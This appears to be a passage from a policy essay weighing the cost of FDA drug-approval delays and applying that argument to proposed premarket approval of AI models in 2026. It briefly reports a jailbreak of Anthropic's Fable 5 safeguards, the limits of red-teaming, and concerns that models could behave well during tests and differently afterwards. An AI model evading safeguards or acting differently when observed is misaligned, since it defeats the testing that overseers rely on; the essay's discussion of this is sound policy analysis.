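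### Gieringer's count of lives

Gieringer tried to compare the two sides in lives and injuries, which avoids putting a dollar value on health. He began with the fall in American death rates between 1950 and 1977 from diseases such as high blood pressure, stroke and tuberculosis. Using published statistics and the opinions of medical experts, he estimated that new drugs accounted for a drop of 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people. If all of those drugs had arrived a year later, this drop would also have come a year later, and 37,000 to 76,000 more people would have died per decade.

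At the time, the FDA took 8 to 19 months to review important drugs. He scaled the number of lives lost per year of delay to those review times, which gave a range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade. The low end leaves out tuberculosis because its main drugs predate 1950.

To estimate the benefits of the FDA's extra strictness, he listed the drug accidents since 1950 that had killed or disabled at least 100 people anywhere in the world. Most of the victims lived in countries with looser rules. He estimated that if the United States had suffered at the same rate as other developed countries, it would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 disabling injuries over 30 years. He rounded the benefit up to 5,000 casualties prevented per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

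The two ranges aren't directly comparable, because the estimate of harm from delay counts only deaths, while most of the casualties in the other range are injuries. Counting only deaths on both sides would make the FDA look worse, because his accident figures imply that it prevents only a few hundred deaths per decade. Including illness on both sides would probably also make it look worse, since his estimate of harm from delay leaves out people disabled by strokes that an earlier drug could have prevented.

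Gieringer's estimate of the deaths caused by delay has a more serious weakness, which he partly admits. Most of the drugs behind the fall in deaths reached the market in the years before 1962, while the FDA's delays were fairly short. His range therefore estimates how many lives a delay would take if new drugs kept saving lives at the same rate, and does not count people who died in any particular decade. Approval also does not guarantee that patients will get effective treatment. Drugs for high blood pressure were on sale in the 1950s, yet a national survey in 1960–62 found that only 11.9% of people with the condition had it under control.

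He also compared the FDA with two different alternatives. He measured the benefits of its review relative to foreign regulators, but he counted the harm from delay as if a foreign regulator needed no time. A government study found that approval was 6 to 18 months faster in four of five foreign countries. Applying that gap to his yearly figures still gives about 16,000 to 114,000 lives lost per decade.

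Even the bottom of that range is higher than his worst case for casualties. The conclusion that delay did more harm than good is therefore fairly robust to arithmetic errors, but it depends on his experts' guesses about how much credit drugs deserve. It also leaves out any benefit from keeping ineffective drugs away from patients who might have taken them instead of something better. In a 1972 dissertation, James Jondrow found that the efficacy rule was worth more to consumers than the cost of the extra testing, but he ignored the harm from delay.

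### Who approves drugs first now

The FDA approved new drugs more slowly than regulators in Britain, France, Germany and Spain from about 1970 to 1993. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* argues that this caution did not make Americans safer, because regulators later withdrew about 3% of approved drugs for safety reasons in the United States and Spain and about 4% in Britain. Those rates are weak evidence, since a strict regulator may also be quicker to withdraw a drug, and a withdrawal counts the same whether it affects a hundred patients or a million.

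The lag has since reversed, and American patients now usually get new drugs before Europeans do. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Aminawung et al., 2012) examined drugs approved between 2001 and 2010. Of the 190 that both American and European regulators approved, 121 were available in the United States first. According to the FDA's annual reports for 2022 to 2024, about two thirds of its new drugs were approved in the United States before any other country.

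This removes the evidence that Wardell relied on, but a regulator can be faster than its peers and still be too slow. Comparing approval dates across countries also doesn't measure drug loss, because a drug that nobody developed is missing from every country.

When Americans get a drug first, they also discover more of its side effects. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's most prominent kind) or a public safety notice, though only three were withdrawn. Such problems were again more common among drugs approved close to a deadline, and among those given accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour.

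Early signs that a drug helps can also be misleading. A study reported by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, found that most cancer drugs given accelerated approval between 2013 and 2023 did not show longer survival or better quality of life within five years. RAPS also reported on another study of a group of cancer drugs, which found that European regulators used fast routes about as often as the FDA but worked from later trial data. Patients in Europe may wait longer for some of these drugs but know more about them when they arrive.

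### How strict a trial should be

Two economists and a statistician have asked how much evidence the FDA should demand from drugs for each disease. By custom, an ineffective drug must have no more than a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Raising this false-positive limit would let more ineffective drugs through, but trials could be smaller and fewer effective drugs would fail.

Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, looked for the threshold and trial size that do patients the least harm overall. They assumed that a drug is equally likely to work or to be ineffective with side effects, and minimised this expected cost:

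½ (N·c₁·α + n·c₁) + ½ (N·c₂·β + γ·n·N·c₂)

- N is the number of people with the disease, and n is the number of patients in each half of the trial.
- α is the chance that an ineffective drug passes, and β is the chance that an effective one fails.
- c₁ is the harm that an ineffective drug does to each patient, set at 0.07 for every disease on a scale where death is 1.
- c₂ is the harm to each patient of going without an effective drug. The model sets it equal to the severity of the disease, calculated from American data on deaths and disability.
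- γ, set at 0.00004, is the cost of making everyone wait while the trial recruits one more patient for each half.

The first bracket is the loss if the drug does not work, and the second is the loss if it does. For pancreatic cancer, the harm from missing treatment, c₂, is 0.71, about ten times the harm from side effects, so the model allows many more false positives. For prostate cancer, c₂ is 0.05, which is less than the harm from side effects.

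| Disease | Severity (c₂) | Best false-positive threshold | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

An earlier version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* found the customary 2.5% significance threshold too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases it covered and too lenient for the other five, which included breast cancer and chronic kidney disease. The published version (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) gives ranges instead of single figures for the best threshold, with 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The widely quoted 27.9% for pancreatic cancer comes from the earlier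 version and is just above the revised range, but the conclusion is the same.

The model probably exaggerates the case for leniency in deadly diseases. It counts the harm of losing an effective drug as the full severity of the disease, as if the drug were a cure, yet it also assumes that the drug's effect is small. Suppose a pancreatic cancer drug would remove only a tenth of the harm, so that c₂ falls to 0.07. The 2015 paper gives a best threshold of 4.5% for a viral pneumonia with that severity and a similarly small number of patients. That is still looser than 2.5%, but far stricter than 27.9%. The threshold should be lower still if fewer than half of the drugs in trials work.

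The calculation still improves on the general complaint that the FDA is too cautious. Friedman's argument implies that the agency is too cautious with every disease, but a single threshold for all diseases is bound to be too strict for some patients and too lax for others.

The agency has begun to allow this kind of reasoning. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, a draft guidance issued in January 2026, covers trials that combine new results with a "prior", a statement of what earlier evidence suggests about the drug. It notes that companies almost always use the 2.5% threshold in conventional trials. For Bayesian trials, however, it says a company could set the standard for success by weighing the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of not approving an effective one. It lists the seriousness of the disease and the availability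 of other treatments as other possible considerations. The draft is not binding, but it proposes taking into account the wrongful delay of effective drugs, which Friedman accused officials of ignoring.

Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek welcome the draft in *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (2026). The agency no longer insists on controlling false positives when a trial draws on substantial earlier evidence, which they call a major break with the past, but it still does when the prior contains no real information. Their main worry is that a company could choose an optimistic prior to make a weak drug look good, so they want companies to state the prior clearly and show reviewers how much it affects the result.

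## The argument applied to approval of AI models

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed at a Senate hearing that an agency license AI systems above a certain level of capability. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two critics of technology regulation, replied in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* (2023). They argued that every industry uses AI, so an agency in charge of all of it would regulate the whole economy. In their view, established companies would help write the rules and use them to raise their rivals' costs. They added that developers update their systems weekly or even daily, which would make many audits out of date before anyone finished them.

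None of this came from Friedman. Thierer and Chilson did not mention drug lag or patients who die waiting, and they even listed the FDA among the agencies that can already remove unsafe products from the market.

The drug argument became prominent in 2026, after the AI company Anthropic built Mythos, a model that raised fears of AI-assisted attacks on computer networks. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was studying an executive order under which companies would release such models only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Federal News Network, *WH 'studying' AI security executive order*, 2026). The same day, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), objected that bureaucratic approval had held back promising medicines and would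 hold back AI too.

### The reply to Hassett

A fuller reply soon followed. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* (2026), whose authors describe the 2023 article as their own, begins instead with beta blockers. It blames the FDA's delays in approving these drugs for thousands of deaths a year, and the agency's delays in general for tens of thousands per decade. Friedman used the same kind of evidence, and these figures have the same weaknesses as Wardell's and Gieringer's. Even if they are right, they show only that premarket approval can cause more deaths than it prevents. They cannot be used to estimate how much harm a delay in releasing an AI model would do.

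The second premise, taken almost unchanged from the drug debate, is that regulators are blamed more for approving something harmful than for delaying something beneficial. Critics of AI approval rules call the people who died waiting an "invisible graveyard".

They make a new point about timing, contrasting the 10–15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10–15 months for which an AI model typically stays current. But the figure for drugs starts at discovery and includes laboratory work that companies would do anyway. It makes more sense to compare the length of the review with the time the model stays current. A 90-day review would take up 20–30% of that time, and a 30-day review 7–10%. The delay would matter, but users would still have the previous model and miss only the improvement, whereas a patient with no other treatment loses the whole benefit of a delayed drug.

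They also argue that delaying a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, could slow progress across the entire economy, because one model might help doctors read scans, chemists find drugs and companies fix security flaws. Friedman's case against the FDA had no equivalent argument, since a drug usually treats only a few diseases. The point is sound, but it applies to harm as well, because a dangerous flaw in a general-purpose model also affects everything people use it for. The essay doesn't estimate the benefits lost to delay or the harm such a flaw could cause.

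The claim that approval favours large companies is closer to Friedman, who thought the FDA protected existing drugs from new rivals. For AI, the concern is mainly that startups and university laboratories cannot afford the necessary lawyers and compliance staff. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, likewise warned that licensing could become a "competitive moat". A last objection is that AI models produce speech, so requiring approval first may violate the First Amendment. This legal argument is also new, and it does not depend on delay causing harm.

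Friedman wanted to abolish the FDA, but the essay leaves the government a role in AI safety through voluntary testing, common standards and a rapid response to concrete threats.

### The orders of May and June 2026

President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI on 21 May but postponed the signing hours beforehand, saying the order "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and David Sacks, a presidential adviser on technology, had each spoken to him since the previous evening, according to press reports cited in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026).

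The draft was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. Companies would have given the government access to frontier models for 90 days before launch, but only voluntarily, and one clause ruled out mandatory licensing. Görgen also points out that the National Security Agency would have done classified testing, whereas the FDA is a civilian agency that publishes its evaluations and has to defend its decisions in court.

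Trump signed a revised order on 2 June that reduced the testing period to at most 30 days. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, considered this little time for officials and a company to agree on how serious a flaw is and then fix it. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying that the order "expressly forbids" new licensing and so would not turn into an FDA for AI.

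Ten days later the government stopped two models without a licensing law. According to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their launch. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone. The models returned on 1 July.

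Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish its order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic saw, the method had uncovered a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. The Cato Institute (2026) called the system "seemingly arbitrary" and complained that the industry had no warning that the government might use export controls this way.

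### What nineteen days without a model cost

To apply Friedman's argument to this episode, we would need to know what people lost during those 19 days. That loss is the difference between what they would have done with Fable 5 and what they did with the next best model. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", but the number of users doesn't measure the loss, because the company's older models and its competitors' models still worked.

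Small differences could still add up. Suppose that a million people would have saved ten minutes each working day by using Fable 5 instead of the next best model. Over the 12 weekdays from 15 to 30 June they would have lost two million hours. If the older models were just as good for their work, they lost nothing. A proper estimate would need to establish:

- What people used the two models for, what they switched to, and how much worse the results were.
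- How much of the work they abandoned, and how much they simply finished in July.
- How many attacks the withdrawal prevented that other models would not have made possible anyway, and how many security flaws stayed open because defenders had lost a good tool.
- Whether AI companies later held back models, or built fewer, for fear of a similar order. This is the equivalent of drug loss and the hardest to measure.

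Researchers could probably answer the first two questions. Everyone lost access at once, for reasons unrelated to their own work, so a study could compare people who relied on Fable 5 with people who used other models. The few days before 12 June are too short for a good baseline, and researchers would learn more from the return of the models on 1 July. Neither Peltzman nor Gieringer had a comparison with so few confounding factors. But the method works only for a model that people have already used, and premarket approval would mostly delay models that the public has never tried.

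### Amodei's two positions

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, largely accepts the complaint about the FDA but wants binding rules for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which does not mention Friedman, he worries that drug regulators will be too slow for the many medicines he expects AI to produce. A drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, which he attributes partly to the assumption that most candidates will fail or prove unsafe. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some experiments and to create faster routes to approval.

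He bases his proposal for AI models on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside experts would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. He treats drugs and AI differently because he expects AI to make drugs safer and more predictable, while AI itself brings dangers that appear quickly and nobody has experience handling.

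Delaying an AI model also delays the medicines it would help discover, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* lists faster drug discovery among the benefits at risk. Amodei's positions conflict slightly here, because a 90-day delay adds about 3% to a process that takes seven or eight years.

Noema's *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence* similarly concedes that regulators wrote excessively strict rules for nuclear power after accidents such as Chernobyl, and that these rules limited a clean and comparatively safe source of energy. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 also followed disasters. If lawmakers are strictest after a disaster, someone who shares Friedman's worries has a reason to want moderate AI rules before one happens. Friedman might have answered that moderate rules rarely stay moderate, and Görgen reports that Sacks had the same fear about voluntary reviews.

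In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), calling for laws requiring risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators inside AI companies and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. According to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, the most concrete proposal was that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one. The wait differs from premarket approval because it restricts a company's own research and does not by itself keep the model from customers. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases.

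The wait would still do unseen harm by delaying later models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal in a forecasting model of how AI might speed up its own development. In their forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted for itself delayed it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model during the wait.

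People who expect superintelligence to cure diseases soon after it arrives would consider those four months a large loss, while people who expect it to be catastrophic would consider them a small gain in safety. Häggström (2026), who is in the second group, wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that the inadequacy of a 14-day wait left him nearly speechless.

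### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves. According to VandeHei and Allen, he argued that the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

Regulatory capture is a different complaint from Friedman's, which is that officials who fear blame delay everyone's products. A captured official goes easy on the companies that have captured him. An agency could have either fault or both.

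The waiting period would be an odd way for a leading company to protect itself. Anthropic's version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so competitors who are behind could use the time to catch up. The accusation of self-protection is more plausible for audits and resident evaluators, which cost a small company almost as much as a large one. But Amodei's earlier proposal covered only models above a computing-power threshold, so it would exempt most of the small models Sacks had in mind.

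VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. This leaves Amodei with a difficult choice between exempting small models, which would let some dangerous ones escape the law, and including them, in which case Sacks is right about the burden.

### How AI models differ from drugs

Daniel Carpenter, who studied how publicity affects the FDA's review times, has also asked whether drug-style approval would work for AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carpenter and Ezell take no position on whether such approval is good for medicine, but they argue that it is workable there because a drug is a definite molecule, and because officials know which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use large trials to measure how often they occur.

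An AI product is much harder to define than a drug. Developers and customers can change a model after testing, by training it further or connecting it to other software, and it is unclear when a changed model becomes a new one that needs approval. Approval at the point of sale may also come too late. A drug that a company abandons before selling it does little harm, but thieves could copy an unreleased AI model and use it.

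No one can calculate the risk as they would for a drug, either, because there are no records from which to estimate the chance that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Developers rely heavily on red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, but testers tend to look for dangers people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming with the stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not allow for a severe enough fall in house prices.

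Harm from AI can also cross borders. Americans escaped most of the harm from thalidomide and practolol because patients abroad took the drugs first. A country that keeps a dangerous AI model off its own market isn't protected in this way if attackers elsewhere can use the model against its computers. It might lose the model's benefits and still suffer the harm, which strengthens both the case against acting alone and the case for international rules.

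Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval in the future. The 1906 drug law let officials act only against products already on sale, and premarket review came decades later, as pharmacology and statistics improved. They suggest that AI regulators could learn what to measure through registration, incident reporting and better tests. But they admit that learning by experience could fail if the first severe harm is hard to recover from. Checks after release are unreliable even in medicine. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies.

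The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) puts more value on approval because it forces companies to learn how their products work. Drug makers had little reason to do so until they needed evidence to enter the market. Large technology companies can treat fines as a business expense, but they cannot ignore a regulator that controls whether they may sell. The institute, which studies the social effects of AI, does not endorse a new agency. It thinks FDA-style review suits particular applications better than general-purpose models, and says the makers of those models seldom make specific, testable claims.

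It also calls for evidence that AI products are effective, not just safe. This would apply to AI the part of the 1962 amendments that Friedman most wanted to repeal. The case for such a rule seems weaker for much of AI than for drugs, because a programmer can usually see whether code runs, while a patient who would have recovered anyway may credit the pill. The case is stronger when an organisation uses AI to make decisions about other people, who didn't choose the product and can't easily check it. Friedman's followers should want the evidence in any case, since nobody can estimate the harm done by delaying a model without knowing how much good it does.

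### Harm to others and the value of a test

Friedman trusted buyers to judge risks for themselves, which makes most sense when they bear those risks. But the victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used the model. In *Capitalism and Freedom*, Friedman accepted that harm to third parties, which he called "neighborhood effects", can justify government action. His trust in buyers is therefore a poor argument against testing AI models for such dangers. His argument that delay does harm still applies, because people who never use a model can also benefit when someone else uses it to fix a security flaw or find a drug.

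Waiting is more valuable when harm cannot be reversed. The FDA can withdraw a bad drug, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because the model ran on computers the company controlled. But no one can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Still, the mere possibility of disaster is not enough to justify blocking a model, or regulators would have to block everything. Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world.

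Whether a delay is justified also depends on how likely the test is to find the danger. In the earlier example of a drug with a 10% chance of being dangerous, a year-long trial was justified only if the drug might kill more than 9,000 people. That assumed the trial was certain to reveal any danger. If it had only a one-in-five chance of doing so, the threshold would rise to 45,000 people. If this weaker test took 60 days instead of a year, the threshold would fall to about 7,400. A test that often misses the danger can therefore still be worthwhile if it is short, but the longer it takes, the more reliable it needs to be.

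Fable 5 shows how far current tests are from proving safety. Before its launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break its safeguards and found no universal jailbreak. The government still ordered its withdrawal within days of the release. Anthropic said that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If so, no model with dangerous abilities could meet Hassett's standard of "proven safe".

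Tests can better show what a model is able to do. If testers get a model to find serious security flaws, they know it has that ability. A failed attempt is weaker evidence, because the testers may not have tried hard enough. Carpenter and Ezell also cite concerns that advanced models could learn to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

### Who would get the blame

With AI, the blame asymmetry may often be reversed. Users notice when a model disappears, and companies complain when the government holds one back. The worst dangers that Amodei describes have not yet happened, so there are no victims for the public to see. When Trump postponed the May order, he worried publicly about being a "blocker", and the people who reportedly called him had money, fame and direct access to the president. This looks much more like Nader's picture of the FDA, in which industry constantly presses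 for approval, than like the Friedmans'.

In May, the administration resisted even voluntary testing. But three weeks later, in June, officials withdrew two models as soon as they learned of a specific, apparently narrow flaw, cutting off users who had done nothing wrong. Both decisions are consistent with a government that responds to whichever harm is easiest to see at the time.

A permanent approval office might behave differently from a president. Its staff would have fewer reasons to care about America's lead over China, and a serious AI disaster could make them more cautious, as thalidomide did with the FDA. Carpenter linked media coverage to faster drug reviews, but if intelligence agencies test AI models in secret, journalists can hardly press for a decision they know nothing about. The public may also be unable to tell whether the agencies blocked a safe model or cleared a dangerous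 one.
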